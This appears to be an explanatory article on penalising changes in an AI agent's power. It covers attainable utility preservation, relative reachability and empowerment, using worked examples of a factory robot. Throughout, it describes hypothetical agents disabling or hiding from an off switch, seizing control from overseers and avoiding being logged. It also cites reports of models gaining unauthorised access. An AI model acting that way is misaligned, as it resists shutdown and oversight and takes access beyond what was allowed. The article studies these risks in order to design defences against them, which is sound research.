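# Penalising changes in an AI agent's power, including its power over its overseers

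## What does it mean to penalise an agent for changing its power?

An impact measure is a number that estimates how much an AI agent has changed the world. Designers use it as a penalty, subtracting from the agent's task reward for the changes it makes. One family of impact measures is based on changes in the agent's power, meaning its ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The agent loses reward for actions that leave it much less able, or in some versions much more able, to do things other than its task. The aim is for the agent to do its task and otherwise stay about as capable as it was, so that its overseers can still stop it or give it a different goal.

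The idea of penalising an AI's impact is a little older than the focus on power. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposed subtracting from an AI's goal a term for how far the world differs from one in which nobody had turned the AI on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested penalising influence itself. Its example is a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of delicate electronics. Even if the robot never spills any water, people might prefer that it not put itself in a position to do so. Relative reachability followed in 2018 and attainable utility preservation (AUP) between 2018 and 2020, and most of the later discussion concerns these two methods.

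Some AI agents have already exceeded the access people gave them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

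Measuring change directly is awkward, because every action rearranges an enormous number of particles and almost none of that matters. Armstrong and Levinstein considered tracking billions of varied quantities, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023) reports an argument against a cruder measure, the amount of mass displaced. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have nudged the Earth very slightly, and that over a billion years the nudge will shift the orbits of the planets. By that measure, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Measuring power offers a way to sort changes by their effect on what agents can do. A broken machine matters because there are now things that nobody can do with it, while a speck of dust in a new place makes no difference to almost any goal.

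### A factory robot with a slightly wrong goal

The designers of a factory robot might reward it for carrying a crate to the loading bay and forget to mention the press on the shortest route. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a factory assistant as its running example and treats such mistakes as a normal part of design. It describes design as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers write a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designers see what went wrong and write a better one. A wrong reward in an early round does little lasting harm, provided the later rounds can still put things right.

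The designers may not be able to fix the problem by correcting the reward afterwards. Suppose the robot drives straight through the press and destroys it. The designers notice, and that same afternoon they rewrite the reward to cover both making widgets and keeping the equipment whole. The robot pursues the new goal faithfully, but it can't make widgets without the press.

Or suppose the press is fine, but the robot has been putting crates in the wrong bay, and an overseer is walking over to switch it off. The robot can't deliver crates once it is off, so if it can predict the shutdown, the plan that earns the most primary reward (the reward for the task its designers gave it) may be to hide behind some shelving where the overseer won't find it. It could choose this plan for the reward alone, without any fear of death. Hiding breaks nothing in the factory, and the robot could still pursue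 the right goal if somebody could reach it and install that goal.

Breaking the press takes abilities away from the robot. Hiding from the shutdown gives it a relative gain, because it keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. Some penalties therefore count gains in power as well as losses, though counting gains needs a separate justification.

### Reward, value and discounting

Researchers usually model the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, in which time moves in steps and what happens next depends only on the current state and the robot's action. A state is a complete description of the factory at one step, including where the robot and the crate are and whether the press works. An action is what the robot does during that step, and doing nothing counts as an action. The reward is a number the robot receives for taking an action in a given state. Here it gets 1 for the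 move that brings the crate into the bay and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that sets what the robot does in each state, or the probability of each action.

The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the present step, 0.9 on the next and 0.81 on the one after. A reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, whereas without discounting the total would be infinite.

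The optimal value of a state, for some reward function, is the most discounted reward the agent can expect from that state if it follows the best possible policy. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, also call this quantity attainable utility. That name is helpful, because the quantity concerns what the agent could get if it tried, whether or not it ever does. A Q-value attaches the same idea to an action. It is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and pursues the goal as well as possible from the next step on:

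$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[V_R(s_{\text{next}})\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward function, $s$ the state, $a$ the action, $V_R$ the optimal value, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over possible next states.

Suppose the robot's route through the press takes two moves and the route round it takes three. The reward for delivery then arrives on the second move or the third, so driving into the press has a Q-value of 0.9 and setting off round it has one of 0.81. Under the primary reward, the crash is worth 0.09 more than the detour, because that reward includes no penalty for crashing.

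### The general form of an impact penalty

An impact penalty supplies the missing weight. In its general form,

$$\text{reward received} = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot d(\text{result of } a,\ \text{baseline})$$

where $d$ measures a difference and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much that difference counts against the primary reward. The baseline is the situation with which the result is compared. What would follow if the agent did nothing is the usual choice, though there are several versions of it and some of them create bad incentives.

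Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that designers can choose the baseline and the measure of difference separately. They also explain why a penalty suits the purpose better than a flat prohibition. An agent crossing a room can take slightly longer and walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A rule against ever doing anything irreversible would protect the vase but also forbid the omelette, even if the designers wanted one. With a sensible λ, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large reward for making the omelette.

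### Attainable utility preservation

AUP fills in $d$ with attainable utilities. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions that the agent does not pursue and uses only to gauge what it could achieve. For each of them the agent estimates a Q-value for the action it is considering and a Q-value for doing nothing (written ∅). The penalty adds up the gaps:

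$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap matters, not its direction. In 2019, Turner and his co-authors used this sum, divided by a scaling term so that the units of the auxiliary goals would not matter. In 2020, they used an average over the goals instead.

In the earlier example, the robot stands beside the press with γ = 0.9, and it now has two auxiliary goals. The first gives a reward of 1 for every step it spends running the press, which it can do from where it stands. The second gives a reward of 1 for every step it spends waiting in the loading bay.

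If the robot does nothing for a step, it can start running the press one step late, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. For the goal of waiting in the bay, the idle step and then the two moves through the press mean that reward starts after three steps, so the Q-value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. (Attainable utility assumes the best policy for the goal in question, even a destructive one.)

If the agent sets off round the press, it would need a step to come back before it could run the press. That makes two steps of delay, so the Q-value for running the press is 8.1. The bay is three moves away by this route, which gives a Q-value of 7.29, the same as for doing nothing. If the agent drives into the press, there is no press left to run, so the Q-value for that goal is 0, but the bay is only two moves away in total, which gives a Q-value of 8.1.

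| First action | Q-value for running the press | Q-value for waiting in the bay | AUP penalty before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Set off round the press | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0.9 |
| Drive into the press | 0 | 8.1 | 9.81 |

The crash lowers the robot's value on one goal by 9 and raises it on the other by 0.81, and AUP penalises both changes. Without the vertical bars, the gain would cancel part of the loss. Before scaling by λ, the crash's penalty is therefore 8.91 larger than that of the first step of the detour, while its primary reward is only 0.09 higher. Considering this first action alone, any λ above about 0.01 makes the detour the better choice. At λ = 0.02, the penalty for the first step of the detour is 0.018, which is small compared with the 0.81 reward for the delivery, so the robot still has good reason to make it.

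The example is easy because one of the auxiliary goals involves the press. Turner and his co-authors make a broader claim, which doesn't require the correct goal to be in the auxiliary set or the designers to know what it is. The claim relies on the idea that abilities tend to go together. Expensive equipment can make many kinds of widget, so damaging it sets back many goals at once, probably including the one the designers should have specified. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hopes that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will also keep its ability to pursue the right one. In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues only "suspect" that attainable utilities are heavily correlated across goals. That caution seems right, because the formula guarantees nothing about goals outside the set.

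Krakovna doubts that a measure with no information about human preferences could be useful. On the podcast AXRP she recalled an example from Stuart Armstrong, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill matters if the water was special, and the measure needs some information about what people want to tell the two cases apart. She was not sure how much she liked the example, but she accepted the general point. She suggested that designers could build in some preferences, for instance by giving different weights to the options an agent might lose.

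### Relative reachability

Relative reachability is a similar approach, but it considers which states the agent can reach rather than which goals it can achieve. An earlier, simpler approach checks whether the agent can still return to a reference state, such as the one it started in. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this check treats all irreversible actions alike. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can never return to the start and the penalty is already at its maximum, so the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

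Their remedy is to ask about every state. The reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ is 1 if the agent is already there, and otherwise shrinks with the number of steps the agent needs on the quickest route: with a discount factor of 0.9, a state four steps away has a reachability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, comparing the state $s$ the agent is in with the baseline state $b$:

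$$d(s;b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(\text{Reach}(b;y) - \text{Reach}(s;y),\ 0\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. The "max" replaces any negative number with zero, so a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing. This makes relative reachability a decrease-only penalty, whereas AUP is an absolute penalty, one that counts gains and losses alike.

Suppose there are three places where the robot can stand and the press is either whole or broken, which makes six states. With a discount factor of 1, all that matters is whether the robot can reach a state, not how long it takes. While the press is whole, the robot can reach all six states, since it could break the press later. Once it has broken the press, and if no repair is possible, it can reach only three. The reachability of each of the other three has fallen from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 3/6, or 0.5. If the robot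 goes round the press instead, all six states stay reachable and the penalty is 0. With a discount factor below 1, the robot is also penalised for making states slower to reach, so the penalty covers repairable damage too. If a broken vase takes an hour to glue together, an intact vase is less reachable than it would be if the vase had never broken.

Krakovna and colleagues write both methods as one formula,

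$$d(s;b) = \sum_{x} w_x \, f\big(V_x(b) - V_x(s)\big)$$

in which $x$ runs over a list of things worth being able to do, $V_x$ is how well the agent could do each of them, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ decides what to make of the difference. For relative reachability the list contains every state and $f$ keeps only the losses. For AUP the list contains the auxiliary goals and $f$ takes the absolute value. Nothing ties the two choices together, so one could just as well build a version of relative reachability that counts gains, or a version of AUP that ignores them. In the factory example, a decrease-only AUP would charge the crash 9 where the absolute version charges 9.81.

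AUP is more general than relative reachability. If it has one auxiliary goal per state, each giving a reward of 1 for being in that state, it measures reachability, provided the agent cannot return to the state and collect the reward again in the same run. AUP also takes less computation. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which means a million values for a factory with a thousand states, while AUP needs only a set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal.

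Both methods measure what the agent itself could do, which is why Naiff and Goel call them "indexical". In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that introduced AUP, Turner started from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in *our* ability to achieve our goals. He then substituted the agent's ability for ours, partly because humanity's is so complicated to define and partly because he found that this led to better behaviour. The substitution is harmless in the case of a broken press, because a press that is too broken for the robot to use is useless to everyone else too. It is less obviously harmless when the concern is whether an overseer can still reach the off switch.

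## Why penalise gains in power as well as losses?

The reason for penalising lost abilities is simple: nobody wants the robot to smash the press. The reason for penalising gains is different and less obvious. Turner and colleagues admit that the choice seems confusing at first, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to pursue the right goal. When Turner published *Towards a New Impact Measure* on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout, a reader asked why accidentally helping a goal should count as badly as accidentally hurting it. Helping a goal isn't bad in itself, but an agent that escapes correction also becomes better able to achieve goals, so counting gains is a way to increase the penalty for escaping.

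### Losses and the unknown goal

The designers don't yet know the right goal and expect to install a better reward later. If different goals require some of the same abilities, an agent that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can probably still pursue the one the designers eventually choose. An action that removes abilities is therefore likely to do harm that the primary reward leaves out, and the penalty roughly estimates that harm.

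Turner and colleagues describe this as regret, which is the reward the agent misses, judged by the correct goal, over all the rounds of design. They suggest loosely interpreting the penalty weight λ as how strongly the designers suspect that the primary reward is wrong. Designers who were certain that their reward was correct could set λ to zero.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that abilities overlap. Turner and colleagues support it with everyday cases, such as somebody who reads their paper and has less time to learn woodworking, or somebody who goes hiking and can't reach the airport as quickly. These cases show only that goals compete for an agent's time and position. The argument needs a stronger kind of overlap, such as many goals depending on one press, and it is weakest where the right goal depends on something that few other goals involve. A photograph pinned above a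 workbench may matter a great deal to the person who put it there, but losing it would barely lower the robot's score on most arbitrary goals. If the penalty is averaged over such goals, the penalty for destroying the photograph would be very small.

This argument gives no reason to penalise gains. By the same reasoning, an agent that has become better at achieving many goals has probably become better at achieving the right one. The argument therefore justifies penalising only decreases, as relative reachability does.

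### Gains and the chance to correct

The argument about losses holds only if the designers can install the better reward. A robot could keep all its abilities and still do lasting harm if nobody can reach it to change its goal. So the designers need to protect their own ability to correct the robot as well as the robot's abilities.

A robot that hides from a shutdown keeps abilities it would have lost by doing nothing, so escape raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. If the penalty uses doing nothing as its baseline, it has to count gains as well as losses to penalise the escape.

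### The off switch in numbers

Suppose an overseer will press the robot's off switch at the end of the current step unless the robot disables the switch now. The discount factor is 0.9. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the robot still running.

If the robot disables the switch, it can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on for ever, which comes to 10. If it does nothing, the step ends with the robot off, and the goal pays 0 from then on. The penalties for disabling the switch are therefore:

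$$\text{decrease-only: } \max(0 - 10,\ 0) = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{absolute: } |10 - 0| = 10$$

The robot also earns a reward for delivering the crate. It needs one step to disable the switch and three more to take the crate round the press, so the delivery is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Doing nothing earns 0. Under the decrease-only penalty, disabling the switch and delivering the crate earns 0.73 whatever the value of λ, so designers could not fix the problem by raising λ. Under the absolute penalty, the same plan earns 0.73 − 10λ, which is below zero when λ is above about 0.073. The robot then does better by letting the overseer press the switch.

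Turner and colleagues give the value of staying on as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the penalty grows as the agent gives more weight to the future. If γ were 0.99, it would be 100, while the delivery would still be worth less than 1.

The auxiliary goal doesn't have to refer to being on. The two goals in the factory example were running the press and waiting in the loading bay. A robot that disables the switch can start either one on the next step, which gives Q-values of 9 and 7.29, while a robot that does nothing gets 0 for both. The absolute penalty is 16.29, and the decrease-only penalty is still 0. Even randomly chosen goals can produce a large penalty for avoiding shutdown, because shutdown interferes with almost everything a robot could do.

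Those zeros depend on the modelling convention that all reward stops at shutdown. In a real factory, the press can stay intact after the robot is switched off, so shutdown would not reduce a reward for an intact press. In simulation, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with a decrease-only penalty disabled an off switch and agents with an absolute penalty did not, but they note that this difference does not hold in a similar simulated world where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the run. The shutdown also has to be imminent for the penalty to be large. If the robot could still disable the switch one step later, waiting would reduce its power only slightly, and a comparison over a single step would give only a small penalty.

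### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Besides escaping shutdown, an agent might gain power by acquiring money, copies of itself, or control of a building, and the off-switch calculation gives no reason to penalise those gains. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) offers a more general reason, which it states as a conjecture: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

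Here, a goal is aligned if every policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent gives more weight to the future, does what people want. Any other goal is unaligned. A catastrophe is an event that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants, and an objective catastrophe does this to many agents at once. An asteroid strike is an objective catastrophe because it ruins the prospects of people, AIs and animals. An agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe suffers a private catastrophe the first time somebody ties one. TurnTrout thinks that human goals are rarely so easily ruined. People who still have energy, resources and time can usually build something good, even after a serious setback, so most catastrophes for people are objective.

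The conjecture rests on two claims. One is that people's long-term prospects stay reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future. The other is that, realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control away only if doing so makes it better able to achieve its own goal. In support, TurnTrout imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for having power. They end up in conflict even though their reward functions are identical, because most of what either could do requires resources, and each would have more if the other were gone. Few agents would pursue power for its own sake, but an agent with an ordinary goal also needs resources, and so do people.

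If this is right, a penalty on gaining power removes the usual incentive to cause a catastrophe, and designers can apply it without first describing human values. TurnTrout allows for exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" goal that rewards hurting people leads to catastrophe directly, without the agent needing to gain power first. An AI that mismanages a power grid might set off a nuclear war. The conjecture also covers only a single capable agent, not the damage that many such agents could do together.

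Joe Collman, commenting on the post, pointed out a gap in the inference. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but they wouldn't necessarily survive if they had some. Similarly, even if power-seeking is the usual cause of catastrophe, an agent with no reason to seek power could still cause one in another way. Collman proposed a stricter wording: for any goal that isn't evil, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. The case for the penalty needs this stricter claim. TurnTrout makes it plausible that power-seeking is a common route to catastrophe, and theorems about which goals reward power-seeking are relevant to how common it is, but this is far from showing that it's the only route.

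Charlie Steiner worried instead that a powerful agent that avoided objective catastrophes while pursuing its goal would still have a reason to dethrone humans, and might do the worst thing it could to people without harming other agents. TurnTrout replied that he didn't plan to make an agent avoid objective catastrophes as such, and only found the concept useful. AUP penalises changes in the agent's own power, so Steiner's agent would have to dethrone humans without becoming much more powerful by the measure in use. A capable agent might manage that, but it wouldn't make the conjecture false.

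### Gains that harm nobody

According to the conjecture, catastrophes come from gains in power, but many gains in power harm nobody. Suppose no shutdown is due and the factory robot spends a step learning to drive faster, so that its quickest trip to the bay takes one move instead of two. Its Q-value for running the press is 9, the same as if it had idled. Its Q-value for waiting in the bay is 8.1 instead of 7.29, because the reward starts after two steps instead of three. The absolute penalty is 0.81, although nobody in the factory is worse off.

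One defence is that the penalty for the driving lesson is small, about a twentieth of the 16.29 for disabling the switch. At λ = 0.05, the robot would lose about 0.81 for disabling the switch, which is more than the delivery is worth, and 0.04 for the driving lesson. TurnTrout makes the same distinction between narrow and general improvements. An agent that tweaks an algorithm for its current task changes its ability to achieve most goals far less than one that devises powerful, widely applicable methods of optimisation. He expects that an AUP agent would make the smallest task-specific improvements that were enough for the task.

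That seems reasonable for a skill as narrow as faster driving, but it is less convincing for programming or learning to read. An agent that learns to program becomes better at nearly everything, just as an agent that escapes shutdown does, and the measured gains could be similar in size. The measure doesn't take into account whether anybody gets hurt. So the conjecture can justify penalising gains as a precaution, but it can't show that each gain deserves a penalty.

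### Useful improvements and falling shelves

Krakovna and colleagues object that penalising gains as well as losses can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses alone. In a comment on TurnTrout's 2018 post, Krakovna worried that it could "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. Her example was the off switch. In the simulated test, something is going to stop the agent, and the simulation doesn't specify whether it is a signal from a supervisor or just an obstacle.

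In the factory, the obstacle might be a heavy shelf about to fall on the robot. If the robot dodges it, it keeps the abilities that the shelf would have destroyed, and the penalty is about the same as for disabling the switch. People would presumably want the robot to dodge the shelf but leave the switch alone. To do both, it needs to know where the threat comes from, and attainable utilities don't include that information.

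TurnTrout treats this breadth as a strength. His 2018 result on survival incentives covers anything that might disable the agent, whether or not it is a designated off switch, and he counts that as neutralising the agent's drive to protect itself. Erring in this direction has some merit, because losing a robot that gets crushed is less serious than having one that evades correction and could pursue the wrong goal for years. The argument looks weaker where people depend on a machine staying on, as they would if it ran a hospital ventilator.

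Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans make a broader complaint about impact penalties, which they call impact regularizers, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They argue that side effects can be neutral or even positive, and that a penalty reflecting only the size of an effect makes the agent perform worse than it needs to. They would add some notion of the effect's value to the measure, which could deal with both the shelf and the driving lesson. But AUP appealed to Turner largely because it needed no information about human values, and designers who can already tell the agent which gains are good have done much of the work that AUP was meant to avoid.

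Another commenter on TurnTrout's post doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. The post lists properties an impact measure should have, and the commenter observed that a flat penalty of 1.01 on every action would satisfy nearly all of them. Rewards in that version of AUP never exceed 1, so an agent under the flat penalty would never act. The commenter thought it was hard to design a penalty that doesn't depend on human values, blocks every catastrophic plan and still lets the agent do some useful work.

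A theorem in the post makes the difficulty more serious. If an action leaves the agent more able, or less able, to achieve its own goal than doing nothing would, then it also changes attainable utility for at least one other possible goal. If the auxiliary set contains every computable goal, every useful action therefore incurs some penalty. The best available answer is that a penalty doesn't forbid an action. The robot can still take its driving lesson if the lesson is worth more than the 0.04 penalty. Whether some penalty level allows most of the useful gains and still stops the dangerous ones depends on how much the two differ in size, and a tidy factory with two auxiliary goals probably makes that difference look larger than it would be elsewhere.

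### Accepting shutdown without seeking it

Shutdown takes away nearly all of an agent's power, but a penalty on losing power need not give the agent a reason to resist. AUP compares the power an agent has after acting with the power it would have if it did nothing, rather than with its present power. When an overseer is about to press the switch, the baseline already includes the loss, so an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty. A reader of the 2018 post asked whether AUP would penalise an agent more for seizing control from humans or for letting them put it in a box. TurnTrout answered that it would penalise seizing control more, provided that the agent would end up in the box if it did nothing.

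The opposite failure is an agent with a reason to switch itself off. It would be useless because it would stop before doing any work. It could also be dangerous, since it might misbehave until somebody pressed the switch if it couldn't reach it itself. Badly specified rewards can produce something like this by accident. Turner and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that died on purpose before a level where points were harder to score. They want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to cause it.

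An example in TurnTrout's post shows how an absolute penalty can deter an agent from disabling its off-switch while penalising shutdown only slightly. The agent lives in a row of three squares and has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if it is in the corresponding square and 0 otherwise. It believes that a human is 95% likely to switch it off, and after shutdown every goal is worth 0. Disabling the switch changes the value of each goal by 1 in 95% of cases, so the average change is 0.95. AUP in its 2018 form divides this by the impact of a small reference action, here 0.5, which gives a penalty of 1.9. The primary reward can't exceed 1, so the agent will never choose to disable the switch. Shutting itself off makes a difference only in the other 5% of cases, so the penalty is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

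If the human is only 0.1% likely to switch the agent off, the same arithmetic gives nearly the reverse.

| Agent's estimate of the chance of shutdown | Penalty for disabling the switch | Penalty for shutting itself off | Penalty for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 1.998 | 0 |

The penalty is large both for an agent that expects to be left running but switches itself off and for one that expects to be shut down but prevents it. Doing nothing always incurs no penalty, so an agent that already prefers doing nothing to either avoiding or causing shutdown will still prefer it after the penalty is added.

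In this example, the penalty for disabling the switch early, before anybody thinks of using it, is only 0.002, but the benefit shrinks along with the penalty. Removing a 0.1% risk of shutdown can add at most 0.001 to the agent's expected reward, which is half the penalty. If the agent waits and then sees the human getting the switch ready, its estimate of the risk jumps to near certainty, and the penalty rises with it. But if the designers allowed the agent more impact by dividing by 2 instead of 0.5, the penalty would be only half of the largest possible benefit, and disabling the switch could be worthwhile for the agent.

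Whatever the agent stands to gain, a penalty of 0.002 for breaking the off switch is too small. It reflects only how likely the overseers were to use the switch that day, but they have lost the switch altogether, including for any later day when they need it.

### The case for counting only gains

In a 2020 revision of AUP, Turner kept the penalty on gains and dropped the one on losses. The revision replaces the auxiliary goals with the primary goal, so the agent is penalised for becoming more able to achieve its primary goal. Penalising losses in that ability makes little sense, because the agent is already trying to earn primary reward and so has a reason to keep the ability to earn it.

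Mild, cautious behaviour often slightly reduces an agent's ability to collect reward. A robot that takes a slow, careful route to the bay ends up less able to collect reward than one that hurries, but its designers want it to be free to go slowly. Finishing a job can reduce this ability to nothing. Suppose the robot is at the edge of the bay with the only crate in the factory. If it waits, it can still earn 1 by delivering the crate on the next step, but once it has delivered the crate, it can earn nothing more. A penalty on losses based only on future reward would punish the robot for completing its task.

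Removing the penalty for losses also has a drawback, which we can see by again using the factory's two auxiliary goals to measure changes in power. All figures below are before scaling.

| What the robot does | Counting only losses | Counting only gains | Counting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives into the press | 9 | 0.81 | 9.81 |
| Learns to drive faster | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Disables the switch just before a shutdown | 0 | 16.29 | 16.29 |
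| Lets a planned shutdown happen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuts itself off when nobody had planned to | 16.29 | 0 | 16.29 |

If the penalty counts only gains in power, the robot is penalised the same amount for wrecking the press as for the driving lesson, because each gets it to the bay one step sooner. Turner's measure would protect the press no better, since the robot doesn't need a press to deliver crates. The robot could also shut itself off without penalty. An agent's primary reward usually gives it enough reason to keep running, but the game-playing agent that died on purpose had a reward that gave it reason to die, and a penalty on gains alone would not have discouraged it.

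How much this matters depends on which harms the designers want to prevent. The revision is meant to prevent catastrophe as the conjecture defines it, which concerns people losing control over the future, and a broken press is far from that. A harder case is a health assistant that earns reward for every day its user isn't ill, because it could earn that reward by killing the user. This wouldn't make the assistant more powerful in any ordinary sense, and would probably get it switched off, so a penalty on gains in general power would do little to prevent the killing. One death is not a catastrophe by the conjecture's definition either. Designers who penalise only gains would still need some other protection against goals that an agent can achieve by destroying things.

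## Can power be measured in bits of control?

Designers have to choose auxiliary goals before they can use AUP. Empowerment, an older measure of power, needs no goals. It is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next.

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed empowerment as a general-purpose drive for animals and robots. Sugar is good for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and all three give their owner more options. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single number for what these have in common. Counting the actions available to an agent would be a poor measure, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions.

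### Actions as a signal

Their solution comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. A sender transmits a signal through a channel, such as a telephone line, and noise may change it before it reaches the receiver. Mutual information is how much the received signal reveals, on average, about the one sent. It depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal, since a sender who always sends the same letter conveys nothing even over a perfect line. The capacity of a channel is the highest mutual information that any mix of signals can achieve, so it depends only on the channel.

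For empowerment, the signal is the agent's choice of actions, and what the receiver gets is the state that follows. If $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting from state $s$, and $S$ is the state $n$ steps later, then

$$\text{Empowerment}_n(s) = \max_{p(A)} \big[ H(S) - H(S \mid A) \big]$$

$H(S)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the resulting state, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the agent's actions are known. The difference is the mutual information. The maximum is over the probabilities $p(A)$ of choosing each action sequence. The agent doesn't have to act according to the maximising probabilities, because empowerment concerns what it could do. In the original definition, $S$ is the agent's own sensor reading, which is equivalent if the agent can see everything.

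Suppose the factory floor has 16 cells and the robot can drive to any of them in the time allowed. If it chooses each cell equally often, the uncertainty about where it will end up is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Knowing its commands removes all of this uncertainty, so the robot's empowerment is 4 bits. If a cage confines the robot to a single cell, its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Where chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so doubling that number adds one bit.

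An agent has fewer bits of control when chance affects the results of its actions. A robot with two cells and two commands, left and right, has 1 bit if the commands always work. If its wheels slip and take it to the wrong cell one time in ten, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits. If they slip half the time, it has 0 bits, because it still visits both cells but its commands don't affect which one it reaches.

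Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for a simulated agent on a grid, with a sensor that gave the rough direction of a signal source as one of 16 readings. They used an evolutionary search to find the set of moves that gave the agent the most empowerment over four steps. Near the source, four different moves were enough for the full 4 bits, so the agent could produce any of the 16 readings. When it started 20 cells away, the search found at most 2.8 bits, equivalent to choosing reliably among about seven readings, because the agent couldn't reach the far side of the source in four steps.

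### The proposal to penalise influence

Researchers have mostly designed agents to increase their empowerment, which can lead the agents to avoid walls and pick up keys. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising empowerment instead. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but a key gives it more, because it can then get out within a few steps and affect the world outside. A penalty would give the agent a reason to leave the key where it is, unless picking it up helps with the task enough to outweigh the penalty.

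The measure handles the off switch well. A robot that can reach 16 cells has 4 bits of empowerment, and a robot that is switched off has 0. If the penalty is the size of the change compared with doing nothing, disabling the switch just before a shutdown incurs a penalty of 4 bits. The designers don't have to choose any auxiliary goals, so they can't choose the wrong ones. Klyubin and colleagues thought the measure's greatest strength was that nobody has to assign meaning to the states from outside. Amodei and colleagues saw a similar promise in it, since even a purely information-theoretic measure can capture a very general notion of influence. But they didn't think their proposal would work as written.

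### A button for a million houses

Their main objection is that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world, which can differ greatly from how much it affects the world. Suppose an agent can choose whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses. The button gives the agent one bit of empowerment because there are two possible outcomes.

A control panel that lets the agent cut off any one house of its choice, or none, has 1,000,001 possible outcomes, or about 20 bits. The penalty for having the panel would be 20 times the penalty for having the button, although the agent could use the panel to cut off at most one house. Raising the penalty weight λ would multiply both penalties by the same factor, so they would stay in the wrong order.

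Empowerment can also be high when almost nothing is at stake. If somebody writes down everything the agent does, each sequence of actions leads to a different page of notes, so the agent has the maximum possible empowerment. This is worrying because overseers who log an agent's actions do much the same thing. If the state includes the log, the agent has less empowerment when nobody is recording it, so a penalty on empowerment gives it a reason to avoid being recorded.

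Researchers have more recently raised a related objection to using empowerment as a goal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that an assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment may choose the wrong controls for them. It can reject controls that would let the person achieve every goal they might have, and choose ones with broad influence over things the person has no use for. A penalty based on empowerment would have the same fault in reverse, since an agent would lose reward for control over trivia. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that a number of bits can't be clearly interpreted as an ability to attain goals, which they consider a key part of power.

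Amodei and colleagues also object that a penalty could lead an agent to destroy a vase just to remove the option of breaking it later. Suppose our robot can reach any of the 16 cells and can either break a vase or leave it whole, which makes 32 reachable states, or 5 bits. Once it has smashed the vase, only 16 are left, or 4 bits. If the robot loses λ per step for each bit it has, smashing the vase saves it λ on each later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total saving is worth 9λ. At λ = 0.1 that is 0.9, more than the 0.81 the robot earns by taking the crate round the press. The robot would save even more by switching itself off.

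Penalising changes in empowerment removes this incentive. Smashing the vase changes the robot's empowerment by one bit compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on the size of the change, whether up or down, would discourage it. But gaining access to the button for a million houses also changes empowerment by one bit, so the penalty for that would be no larger than for smashing the vase.

### What counts as one action?

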